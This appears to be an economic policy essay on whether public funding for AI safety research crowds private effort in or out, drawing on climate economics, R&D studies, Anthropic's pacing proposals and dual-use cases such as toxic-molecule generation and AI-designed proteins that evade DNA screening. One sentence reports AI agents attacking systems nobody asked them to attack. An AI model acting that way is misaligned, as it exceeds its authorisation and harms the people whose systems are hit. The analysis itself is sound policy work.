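Sandberg expects new funding to go unopposed only if it avoids the fight over existing resources. A programme that avoids that fight is also likely to leave dangerous development alone. Redwood Research describes a similar problem inside companies, where a developer under pressure from staff or regulators may do the least that will satisfy them, and the effort can end up as "safety theater". A government under pressure from worried voters has much the same incentive.

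This argument is about motives, however, and does not show that a government has given up regulation in favor of research funding. Showing that would require a case in which officials were ready to adopt a rule, announced research money and dropped the rule as a result. In the United States, federal research money has recently coexisted with state safety laws and federal holds on model releases, which does not suggest that funding rules out regulation. But different authorities made these decisions, so any one of them could still have weakened its own plans to regulate.

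Fox's argument for an alignment fund is a partial reply, because if competition and low public concern have already blocked the rules, there are none for research money to replace. This holds only while rules have no chance of passing. Once legislators begin to consider them, opponents can cite the fund as a reason to wait.

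## The case for combining investment with taxes or limits

A third view is that governments should fund the safer path and also tax or limit the dangerous one. The clearest model for this approach comes from climate economics. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) examines how a government could move an economy from dirty to clean technology before the damage became irreversible. "Directed technical change" means that researchers choose which kind of technology to improve, and that prices and policies influence their choice.

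### How a temporary subsidy can tip research

In the model, clean and dirty inputs, such as solar and coal power, combine to make everything people consume. Each scientist decides every period whether to improve clean machines or dirty ones, and goes wherever the expected profit is higher. The profit from clean research, divided by the profit from dirty research, is

h × p^(1/(1−α)) × L × A

Every letter except α is a ratio of clean to dirty. The ratio h compares the chances that a research project succeeds, p the prices of the two inputs, L the number of workers, and A how productive the machines already are. The exponent depends on α, the share of income that goes to machines. Scientists therefore favour the sector with the larger market and more existing knowledge, since each improvement builds on the last. But prices draw them toward the less advanced sector, which can charge more because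 it produces less.

Which pull is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how easily users can replace one input with the other. When ε is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and research goes to the more advanced sector. Suppose clean machines are half as productive as dirty ones, α is one third and ε is 3. If projects in both sectors are equally likely to succeed, clean research earns roughly 40 per cent as much as dirty research. Every scientist then works on dirty machines, the gap widens, and pollution grows until it causes a disaster.

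A subsidy that raises the profits from clean research by a little over 150 per cent would lead scientists to switch to it. As clean machines improve, clean research becomes more profitable, and eventually scientists would stay with it even without the subsidy. Delay raises the cost of the subsidy, because dirty machines keep improving in the meantime and the subsidy then has to last longer.

How well this works depends on ε:

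- With strong substitutes (ε of at least 1/(1−α), or 1.5 when α is one third), dirty production stops growing. A temporary subsidy averts disaster if the environment is in good enough condition to survive the transition.
- With weak substitutes (ε between 1 and that threshold), all research moves to clean technology but dirty production keeps growing. One reason is that clean progress makes the whole economy more productive, including the factories that build dirty machines. Only a permanent policy averts disaster.
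- With complements (ε below 1), a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect on where research goes, and the economy has to stop growing to avoid disaster.

Even when clean production is a strong substitute for dirty production, the best policy in the model combines a tax on dirty production with a research subsidy. The tax reduces current pollution, and the subsidy steers research toward clean technology. A government that used only the tax would usually have to set it higher so that it also steered research, and consumers would lose more than necessary.

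But this argument supports the tax only as a way to lower the cost of averting disaster. With strong substitutes, the subsidy alone is enough to avert it. Anyone who uses the model to argue that AI needs limits therefore has to show that safe and dangerous AI are not strong substitutes.

### Why AI fits the model badly

Unlike solar and coal power, safe and dangerous AI seldom compete for the same customers. An alignment method makes a capable model safer, but customers don't buy it as a substitute for the model. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a similar case, in which research can make machines either more productive or less polluting, as a chimney filter does. Subsidies for filters can still prevent disaster, but they have to be permanent and they slow growth, because a filter cleans up the dirty machine without replacing it. If safety research is like the filter, a government could not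 fund it for ten years and then expect the market to take over.

The model also assumes that better fossil-fuel technology does not directly lead to better renewable energy. Its results still hold if the sectors borrow some knowledge from each other, provided that clean technology can eventually advance on its own. AI safety researchers, by contrast, need capable models to study, and they share methods and colleagues with the people who build them. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that in November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was moving more than 100 staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards. Dozens had already moved in earlier months. A company that can move staff this quickly can also move them back. Chips can be reassigned just as easily, which is why the effect of extra safety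 computing in Gan's model depends on which activity loses that computing.

Danger is also harder to tax than carbon. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a government can charge by the tonne, but AI danger has no agreed unit. A tax on computing power would apply to a hospital's tumour model and a safety laboratory's experiments as well as to a model that can plan a cyberattack. The government could exempt safety work only if its inspectors could tell it apart from capability work. Limits on how companies train or use particular models avoid some of this difficulty, although someone still has to decide which models are dangerous.

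In a two-country version of the model, Acemoglu and colleagues find that regulation in rich countries alone may prevent a global disaster if clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes. This is less likely to work for AI, because a foreign developer has little reason to switch to a safer technology that does not do the same job.

### What happened with clean energy

Evidence from the car industry supports the model's account of how researchers choose. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) studied patents across 80 countries over several decades. It included only the most valuable patents, those filed in Europe, Japan and the United States, and counted electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and combustion engines as dirty. It used fuel prices as a proxy for a carbon tax. General Motors sells disproportionately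 in the United States and Toyota in Japan, so a tax change in one country affects the two firms differently. Such differences helped separate the effect of prices from worldwide trends.

When fuel prices rose, firms patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. They also tended to stay with whichever kind they had developed before, and to favor the kind that other firms were developing in the countries where their inventors worked. A price on the dirty product can therefore redirect research, though it has to outweigh a firm's tendency to continue its earlier work.

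Aghion and colleagues also discuss "grey" innovation, which makes combustion engines more efficient. A more efficient engine burns less fuel per mile, but it also makes petrol cars cheaper to run and so increases demand for them. Total emissions may rise or fall. Similarly, making a general-purpose AI model safer could reduce the risk from each use but lead more people to use it for risky work, so total risk could also rise or fall.

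Clean patents cut pollution only if the new machines replace the old ones. York (2012), in *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?*, measured how much replacement took place in up to 132 countries between 1960 and 2009. After adjusting for demand, York found that each extra kilowatt-hour of clean electricity displaced only about 0.09 kilowatt-hours of fossil electricity, so a country would need more than 11 clean kilowatt-hours to displace one from fossil fuels. For energy use as a whole, each clean unit displaced between 0.13 and 0.22 fossil units. York concluded that suppressing fossil fuels directly, for example with a carbon tax, would probably work much better than just adding clean energy.

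These figures may understate displacement. A country with fast-growing demand for power tends to build both fossil-fuel and alternative plants, and York's adjustments for national income and similar factors may not capture all of that demand. The figures are also a poor guide to wind and solar power, which were still tiny at the time. But a later study of 146 nations, *Where are Fossil Fuels Displaced by Alternatives?*, also found only partial displacement worldwide between 1960 and 2021. York did not compare countries with and without carbon taxes, so the conclusion about taxes is an inference.

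Clean power has since started to cover the growth in electricity demand, but has barely begun to reduce existing fossil generation. The energy think tank Ember calculated that in the first half of 2025 solar and wind generation grew by slightly more than world electricity demand, while fossil generation fell by less than 1 per cent. Many governments had combined subsidies with carbon prices or pollution rules, so this progress does not show what subsidies could have done alone.

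### Why safety research may need limits

Economists including Acemoglu and, separately, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have proposed that governments steer AI toward making workers more productive instead of replacing them. They are mainly concerned with jobs and wages, not catastrophe, but they too start from the idea that market incentives may push AI in a direction that is bad for society.

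In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) apply a related argument to the danger of losing control of AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that at least matches the most competent people at every intellectual task. They borrow a simple model from Joe Carlsmith. A developer's capability frontier is the most capable AI it has built so far, and its safety range is the most capable AI it could build safely. Safety research extends the safety range, and evaluation shows whether the frontier is about to pass it. If it is, the developer has to hold back, and the warning is of little use if the developer cannot do so.

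Much safety research consists of such evaluation, including tests for dangerous capabilities and forecasts of progress. Other methods, such as those for safely using a model that may be untrustworthy, work only up to a certain level of capability. Even if a government has no way to stop an unsafe model, a worrying test result can help the developer repair the model or help defenders prepare. The argument therefore slightly overstates the problem when it implies that such a government wastes much of the money it spends on safety research.

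The speed of AI development affects even research that nobody needs to enforce. If development runs twice as fast, researchers who would have had 12 months to study a generation of models before the next one arrived have only six. Competition may also draw people and AI systems away from safety work.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also describe the reply that alignment research may depend on progress at the frontier. More capable models are better subjects to study, and they may do safety research themselves. A new model that did this research three times as fast as the old one could produce in six months what would otherwise take 18. This is a good reason not to slow down while models are too crude for researchers to learn much from, but a weaker reason to rush past models that are already worth studying.

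### Amodei's pacing proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly argued that investing in risk prevention was not enough and that developers also had to slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention could keep up. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria.

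He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in the Hugging Face incident, AI agents had attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He believed an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment.

Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and speed limits, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for US legislation. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block any that posed an unacceptable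 risk. A "speed limit" would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help develop its successors. Amodei still rejects a full pause because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first and believes that companies can build it safely.

He also wants regulation in addition to legal liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability alone gives companies the wrong incentives. But in the economist Joshua Gans's model of two competing research paths with uncertain harms, liability usually works better than restrictions set in advance. A company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, however, so liability is weakest against the largest harms.

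In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### What one company's limit can achieve

Anthropic has adopted parts of the plan voluntarily. It has postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving later ones. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the difference to pressure from investors.

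According to Amodei, the training delay helped Anthropic move more people to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If so, the limit on training helped free people for protective work.

Anthropic's pretraining delay, however, may do very little to slow capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

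A waiting period should do more, because it applies to each new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, so their results are not independent of Lifland's. Both analyses assume that the wait continues the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

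| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

Even 126 days is only about a third of a year, but Amodei hoped for one or two years. Gould and Bostock explain that developers keep using their current best model, which is only slightly less capable than the new one.

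Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the forecast of two to three days, because a six-week delay could erase much of Anthropic's lead over its rivals while hardly changing when somebody first builds a dangerous system.

Some critics want much stronger limits. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down slightly is no substitute for stopping. Lifland favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiating an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

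Whether a delay of a few months is enough depends on how far behind the defences are. If public funding has already cut the gap between a dangerous capability and its defence from a year to four months, an industry-wide limit that delays the capability by four months would close the remaining gap, but a three-day delay would hardly change it.

The limit must also not delay defensive work. Amodei's waiting period covers only research on improving future models, so defenders could use a new model immediately if they had access to it. But Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, and that pause could keep those models from many defenders.

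## Whether public research money replaces private effort or attracts more

Supporters and critics of public investment both rely on assumptions about whether government money crowds private research in or out.

*Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, a survey by the economists Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole, uses a simple model to show how public research money can either replace private spending or attract more of it. A company ranks its possible projects by expected return and funds them in order until the return no longer covers the cost of raising money. Suppose money costs a drug company 10 per cent a year, and it expects to earn 20 per cent on a heart drug, 12 per cent on a painkiller and 8 per cent on a vaccine. Without public funding, it develops the heart drug and the painkiller. If the government pays for the painkiller, the company saves its own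 money and no extra research happens. If the government pays for the vaccine, the research happens only because of the grant. If the government instead builds a test facility that lowers the cost of developing the vaccine and raises its expected return to 11 per cent, the company will fund the vaccine itself, so public money has attracted private money.

An agency that wants a record of successes has a reason to choose the painkiller over the vaccine, because the painkiller is more likely to succeed. David, Hall and Toole regard this pressure as one cause of crowding out.

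### Why the older studies disagreed

In 11 of the 33 sets of results the survey compares, public research money replaced private money on balance. This was much more common in studies of individual companies or their divisions (9 of 19) than in studies of whole industries or economies (2 of 14).

One reason for the gap is that governments and companies respond to the same opportunities. When gene splicing became possible, both had good reason to spend more on biotechnology, so their spending could rise together even if neither influenced the other. Comparisons of companies have a similar weakness, because companies that are already good at research tend to win more public money.

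The choice of companies to study can also change the result. In 1957 David Blank and George Stigler compared 1,564 US manufacturers and found signs that government contracts replaced private research. When they looked only at companies that did some research, the effect almost disappeared. Among companies with more than 5,000 employees, where their data were most reliable, those with more publicly funded research also tended to do more private research.

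David, Hall and Toole doubt that there is a single right answer. Drawing on a model by David and Hall, they say public money is more likely to attract private research spending when the government pays for a small share of all research, when higher pay quickly brings in more researchers, and when the returns on private research fall slowly as companies do more of it. Grants are also more likely to attract private spending than contracts are, because companies hoping to sell to the government would often have paid for some of the contracted research themselves. AI meets the first condition, since private spending is far larger than public spending, but it fits the second less well because experienced AI researchers are hard to produce quickly.

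### Estimates from defence budgets

Governments may fund an industry because its research is shrinking or because it is already booming, and either practice distorts a simple comparison of public and private research spending. Moretti and colleagues therefore used changes in defence research, which mostly follow wars, elections and terrorist attacks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, US defence research grew by a third in three years. Aerospace depends far more on defence money than textiles do, so it stood to gain far more, whatever the state of research in either industry.

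They estimated each industry's defence research funding by multiplying its country's total defence research budget by a predicted share for that industry, based on how the United States and France had divided their own budgets. They used this estimate instead of the money each industry actually received because politicians might have steered that money too. The estimate served as an "instrument", a source of variation in public funding that should affect private research only through that funding.

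In simplified form, their main equation is

ln R = α × ln S + controls

R is the research companies pay for themselves, and S is the public money companies received for research the year before. The elasticity, α, is roughly the percentage by which private research rises when public funding rises by 1 per cent. The data cover 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009. The controls remove lasting differences between industries in each country, worldwide changes in each industry, and steady national trends.

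The preferred estimate of α is 0.518, which means that a 10 per cent rise in public funding leads to about 5 per cent more private research. Moretti and colleagues (2025) give a range of 5 to 6 per cent, but this understates the uncertainty. The standard error is 0.204, so the true response could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 9 per cent.

Companies might also have increased their research because they expected the military to buy more aircraft, rather than because of the research money. Moretti and colleagues tested this by checking whether military purchases and wages unrelated to research predicted private research. Neither did, which makes this explanation less likely.

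In French records covering about 12,500 companies, a company whose public funding rose by 10 per cent spent only about 1.2 per cent more of its own money on research, and the margin of error just includes zero. The effect on a whole industry may be larger because a grant to one company also stimulates research at others, which a comparison of individual companies would miss.

### From percentages to money

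Since an elasticity compares percentages, its value in money depends on how much each side already spends:

extra private money per extra public dollar = α × R / S

Suppose a government gives an industry 10 billion dollars for research and companies add 30 billion of their own. Another 1 billion of public money is a 10 per cent rise. If private research spending then grows by 5 to 6 per cent, companies spend an extra 1.5 to 1.8 billion.

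The same elasticity implies very different amounts of private spending in different settings. Moretti and colleagues calculate that an extra public dollar brings in 6 private dollars at the average spending levels in the international data. In US aerospace, where the government already paid for almost half of companies' research, their estimate implies only 64 cents. The smaller elasticity for French companies implies 85 cents per euro.

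*Fact of the Week* (2021), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, reported that each dollar of US defence research adds almost 52 cents of private research. That figure appears to come from reading the elasticity of 0.518 as a dollar amount, when it is a ratio of percentage changes.

The formula also fails when private spending is far larger than public spending, as it is in AI. If companies spent 200 times as much as the government, the formula would predict more than 100 extra private dollars for every public one. More likely, companies would hardly notice such a small change in public funding.

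The estimate also covers only public money spent on research inside companies. When Moretti and colleagues included public funding for universities and government laboratories in their analysis, they found that it had no significant effect on private research. This matters for AI safety because much of the money in proposals for alignment research would go to these institutions.

### Health research and small companies

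University research may take longer to influence companies. David, Hall and Toole describe a study by Toole of the US drug industry, which found that private research responded to public basic research after six to eight years. A 10 per cent rise in the accumulated stock of public research led to about 5 per cent more private research.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues estimated in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2015) that an extra $10 million of funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) led to 2.3 more private patents. They relied on the NIH's rigid peer-review rules, which sometimes give one research area more money than another for reasons unrelated to its promise. Patents are a result of research, so this estimate does not measure how much more the companies spent.

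Companies can probably adopt a published AI method much faster than a drug company can turn basic biology into a medicine. But if AI safety followed the drug industry's timetable, a programme that began in 2027 would attract little private research before 2033.

Most of the evidence on small companies comes from the US Small Business Innovation Research programme, which requires federal agencies with large research budgets to reserve part of that money for small companies. Two studies of the programme reached opposite conclusions.

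In *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, Wallsten (2000) found that the grants replaced private research spending dollar for dollar. To separate the effect of the grants from the strengths of the companies that won them, Wallsten used the size of the budgets each company could compete for. A company whose work suits an agency with a large budget should win more awards, however good its research. In a later article, *The R&D Boondoggle*, Wallsten reports that each award was worth about $500,000 and was accompanied by a fall of about $530,000 in the company's own research spending.

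The sample contained more than 500 companies, but this result comes from the 81 that were publicly traded and so had to disclose their research spending. The margin of error runs from a fall of about $80,000 to a fall of nearly $1 million. Companies probably cut some of their own spending, but the data cannot establish that they cut a full dollar for every dollar they received.

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied the same programme at the US Department of Energy, where officials rank the applicants. Companies just above the cut-off for a grant should closely resemble those just below it, so later differences between them are probably due to the grant. An early-stage award roughly doubled a company's chance of raising venture capital afterwards, from 10 to 19 per cent in an earlier version of the paper, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014). Patents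 and revenue also increased, and the effects were stronger for companies that had trouble raising money.

Both findings could be right. Wallsten measured how much listed companies spent on research after winning larger awards meant for product development. Howell studied mostly young companies and measured whether they could attract investors after an early grant. A listed company can usually raise money for a good project, so a grant is more likely to replace its own spending. A start-up that cannot pay for its first tests may have no research spending for a grant to replace.

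A frontier AI lab resembles the listed company. If it can raise billions from investors, it could probably afford safety tests without a grant, although it might not choose to run them. A grant to a university group or a small evaluation company is more likely to fund work that would not have happened otherwise.

Wallsten blames the way officials choose projects. The programme's rules told them to look for commercial potential, just as a private investor would. Government auditors then surveyed only the winners. When the Defense Department's projects sold less well than those of other agencies, the auditors even asked whether the department should give more weight to commercial success. Wallsten would prefer the programme to fund some rejected proposals at random and refuse some approved ones, so that evaluators could compare the results. A funder of AI safety research could do the same with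 applications that reviewers find hard to rank.

### What happens when governments cut research

Cuts in public funding may affect private research more than increases do. David, Hall and Toole report a study in which Edwin Mansfield and Lorne Switzer interviewed research executives at 25 companies working on energy technology. The executives said that an extra dollar of public money led their companies to spend 6 cents more of their own money over two years and nothing extra after that. They said that a one-dollar cut led their companies to spend 25 cents less over two years and another 19 cents less in the third.

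On these figures, if a government raised funding by $100 million and later cut it by the same amount, private research spending would first rise by $6 million and then fall by $44 million. The interviews covered few companies, and executives may misjudge how they would behave. Still, the asymmetry is plausible because a company that has closed a laboratory cannot easily reassemble its staff. A safety programme that depends on a yearly budget vote could do lasting damage if it hires specialists and then runs out of money.

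### When researchers are scarce

Higher spending does not always mean more research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, points out that most research spending goes on salaries and that the number of scientists responds slowly to pay. When the US government spent more on research, scientists' pay rose, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concludes that conventional estimates of how well research funding works may be 30 to 50 per cent too high.

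Companies without public money then have to pay more for the same people. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year to employ 500 researchers at $200,000 each, and a public programme drives their pay up to $220,000. If the company raises its budget to $105 million, it can employ only 477. Its spending has risen by 5 per cent, which would look like crowding in, but its research staff has shrunk by almost 5 per cent.

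Rising pay may therefore explain part of the apparent crowding in found by studies of whole industries, but probably not all of it. In the international data, Moretti and colleagues found that public funding was associated with a larger rise in research jobs than in research pay. They suggest that researchers may have moved in from other industries or countries. The job and pay results are simple correlations, and the versions that use the defence instrument are too imprecise to be conclusive.

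Pay can also rise without a shortage of workers. Howell and Brown, in *Do Cash Windfalls Affect Wages?*, found that research grants to small companies raised the earnings of existing employees, with larger gains for those who had been there longest. This looks more like companies sharing a windfall with staff than bidding for scarce recruits. The grants also led companies to employ more people.

A shortage of AI researchers could easily be enough to push out safety research. If a large public programme raises pay for everyone who can train or test advanced models, the employers most likely to lose staff are those that cannot match the new salaries. A frontier lab can match them, as Meta's reported billion-dollar offer to one researcher suggests, but a university group or a non-profit that tests models usually cannot. Many of these poorer employers work on safety.

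A government can reduce this problem by training people. A fellowship that turns a physicist into an alignment researcher adds to the supply of safety researchers, whereas a new institute that recruits only experienced staff mostly moves them from one employer to another. Training takes time, and graduates may still join a capability team, so a training programme does more for safety if its graduates can find jobs in safety research.

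### Which private research grows or shrinks

Studies of whether public funding attracts private research money usually count every private dollar the same. That makes sense for a government seeking economic growth, but it can mislead one trying to reduce danger from AI.

Suppose a government spends $1 billion on safety research and companies respond by spending another $1.5 billion. If the companies spend it all on safety, safety research grows by $2.5 billion. But if the public research makes AI agents more reliable, companies might instead spend $1.2 billion on more capable agents and only $300 million on safety. Safety research would then grow by $1.3 billion and capability research by $1.2 billion. An economist who measured only total spending would find the same crowding-in effect in both cases.

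Even the less favourable outcome might reduce risk, because an extra $1.2 billion would add little to what companies already spend on capabilities, while $1.3 billion would be more than three times Fox's upper estimate of the world's yearly spending on alignment. General civilian research lacks this advantage, because any capability research it attracts comes without added protection.

Public funding may also attract private research in other countries. Moretti and colleagues found that when one country's government funded more research in an industry, companies in the same industry elsewhere generally spent more on research too, especially in countries with similar technology. They suggest this may be because governments require publication of the results or support more basic research, either of which would help foreign companies. This effect is welcome for safety research, but a government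 that funds general AI research to make its own AI sector more benign could also stimulate capability research in a rival country.

A grant lets the government choose the research project, while a tax credit leaves the choice to the company, which David, Hall and Toole expect to favour work that pays off quickly. Grants may also produce more research for the money. Moretti and colleagues estimate that a US tax credit costing $11.3 billion raised research spending by $14.2 billion, while the same money in grants would have raised it by $30.7 billion. They admit that this calculation is very uncertain. A tax credit limited to security research, such as the one Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, would give the government some control, but companies would still pick the security projects that suited them best.

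### When crowding out would help

Governments have sometimes tried directly to draw people away from dangerous work, for example by giving grants to former Soviet weapons scientists. Energy research is a closer comparison for a commercial industry like AI.

In *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?*, Popp and Newell (2009) examined how growth in companies' energy research affects other research. They found no sign that this growth drew money from industries that do little energy research, such as food or textiles. Among 31 companies with patents in alternative energy, a category that included solar and wind power but also liquid fuels made from coal, each additional alternative-energy patent was associated with roughly one fewer patent of another kind. This result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis, and they found no clear effect among 13 companies with patents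 in cleaner car technology.

Popp and Newell also looked at which research declined at 12 oil companies as alternative energy research grew. In years when alternative energy made up a larger share of the companies' patents, oil refining usually made up a smaller share (a correlation of −0.70). From 1973 to 1987, the share of patents on drilling wells also tended to fall when the share for alternative energy rose. The new research thus seems to have displaced work that would have helped companies produce more fossil fuel, which an environmental agency would welcome.

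The correlations somewhat overstate the evidence for displacement, because shares must add up to 100 per cent and a rise in one forces a fall in others. The numbers of patents of every kind tended to rise and fall together. This link was weakest between refining and the alternatives, which is at least consistent with some displacement.

Popp and Newell studied research that companies paid for themselves, so their results do not show how an oil company would respond to a public grant to somebody else. The energy crises of the 1970s also gave companies a commercial reason to look for alternatives to oil. A university's safety grant gives a frontier AI lab no similar reason to drop capability research. To shift the lab's research in the same way, a government would probably have to make safety research more profitable for the lab, or capability research less so.

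Competition for researchers may still be stronger in AI than between the food and energy industries, because the same people can often do both capability and safety work, as Anthropic's recent staff transfers showed. A public institute could in principle attract these researchers too.

Whether this slows capabilities depends on who fills the empty posts. Suppose an institute hires 100 researchers, 40 from frontier capability teams and 60 from universities and small safety groups. If the labs replace 35 of the 40, their capability teams shrink by only five people. If those replacements also come from universities and safety groups, those employers lose 95 people in total. Many of the institute's staff will still do useful work, but some would have done it anyway. To attract people the labs could not easily replace, the institute would probably have to offer something other than money, such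 as unusual access to models or more freedom to publish.

### Chips and automated research

In the industries economists have studied, most research spending went on staff. Frontier AI research also needs enormous amounts of computing power, and a government that buys chips for a public research centre competes for them much as it competes for staff. If manufacturers cannot quickly make more, each chip the government buys leaves one fewer for other buyers. Those who can pay least will probably drop out first, so a public computing centre may take more chips from start-ups and universities than from the leading labs. If start-ups and universities can use the centre, they may lose little, but the leading labs will not slow down.

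AI systems are also taking over more of the research work, so a lab that loses ten researchers can replace part of their output by running more copies of its model. As this continues, hiring people away from capability teams will slow progress less, and a public safety programme will need computing power and access to strong models as well as staff.

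## Whether benign AI research also advances dangerous capabilities

Public research can advance dangerous capabilities even if it attracts no private money and takes no staff from safety groups, because anyone who reads the results can build on them.

### From university laboratories to AI companies

Neural networks and reinforcement learning, two of the methods behind today's AI models, owe much to publicly funded research. A neural network learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. The US Office of Naval Research paid for Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network that he demonstrated in 1958. It also helped fund the 1986 work in which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, now the standard way to calculate the adjustments. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions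 earn a reward. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton developed much of the method's modern form at the University of Massachusetts, starting with a project that the US Air Force funded.

Companies later built on both. In 2012 Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto used a neural network to win an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and Google bought their start-up the next year. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, combined neural networks with reinforcement learning to play Atari games. DeepMind tested the system on software that researchers at the University of Alberta had written.

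This history shows that research results can be used far beyond their original purpose, but not how much longer companies would have taken to reach the same point without public money. Backpropagation needed faster chips and larger collections of images, which took 26 years to arrive, and no official in 1986 could have foreseen chatbots. Some of the early funders were armed forces, which are unlikely to have expected their research to stay peaceful.

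### Drug discovery and biological AI

Medicine offers a more direct example, because a benign task and a dangerous one can be almost identical. The US National Institutes of Health funded machine-learning software at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to search for new drugs. The software penalised toxic molecules so that it would propose safe drugs. To prepare a talk for an arms-control conference, the company's researchers made it reward toxicity instead, and it proposed highly toxic molecules.

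*Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (King's College London, 2022) reports that the researchers had spent decades using computers to improve health, and admitted that the possibility of misuse "had never previously struck us". They recommended that funding applications include a statement of the work's wider effects, which a public funder could easily require. Nobody made any of the molecules, so the case shows that someone could redirect the software, but not that they could carry out an attack with it. Still, the research did not have to fail or leak to become dangerous, because software that is good at recognising toxicity is useful both to people who want to avoid it and to people who want to cause it.

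Biological AI tools have since become more capable, and few have safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that rated 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse. Of these, 61.5 per cent were fully open source, so about one in seven of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse and were openly available. Another study found safeguards of any kind in only 3 per cent of 375 tools. Researchers have also used a biological AI model to design a substantially modified virus, though it infects bacteria, not people.

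How much this raises the risk of an attack is much less certain. An attacker still has to obtain materials and carry out difficult laboratory work, and researchers cannot legally test the whole process. Bengio and colleagues report that in early trials, general-purpose AI had little or no effect on how well novices did harmless stand-in tasks, while in a more recent trial it helped them substantially.

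Companies that make DNA to order can help prevent misuse by comparing orders with known dangerous sequences and refusing any that match. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that open-source AI tools, which scientists use to design new medicines, could rewrite dangerous proteins so that the screening software did not reliably recognise them. The team then developed and distributed patches that greatly improved detection.

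Eric Horvitz of Microsoft led the project. In Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, he presents it as proof that people can invest in innovation and safeguards at the same time. The team worked discreetly for ten months before publishing, so that DNA companies could install the fix before most people knew about the weakness. But the gap existed because protein design had advanced faster than the screening, and that could happen again. In a comment collected by the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that gathers scientists' reactions to new research, an expert said that predicting which future synthetic proteins will be dangerous is a significant challenge.

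### How learning from human feedback became a product

Research that aims to make AI systems safer can also make them more capable. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which began partly as alignment research and became a basis of commercial chatbots.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train AI systems for tasks in which people can recognise a good result but cannot easily define one. They referred to concerns that AI systems would pursue badly specified objectives instead of what people want. Their method repeats three steps:

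1. The system makes several attempts at a task, and a person compares two short video clips and picks the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the clips that people prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the original system to earn high scores from the reward model.

The reward model turns scores into predictions with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

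where r is the total score of a clip. If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. If A scores one point more than B, it predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task for which it is hard to write a reward by hand.

Christiano and colleagues, including Dario Amodei, also expected that solving this problem would make reinforcement learning useful for many more tasks, so the commercial value of the work was clear from the start.

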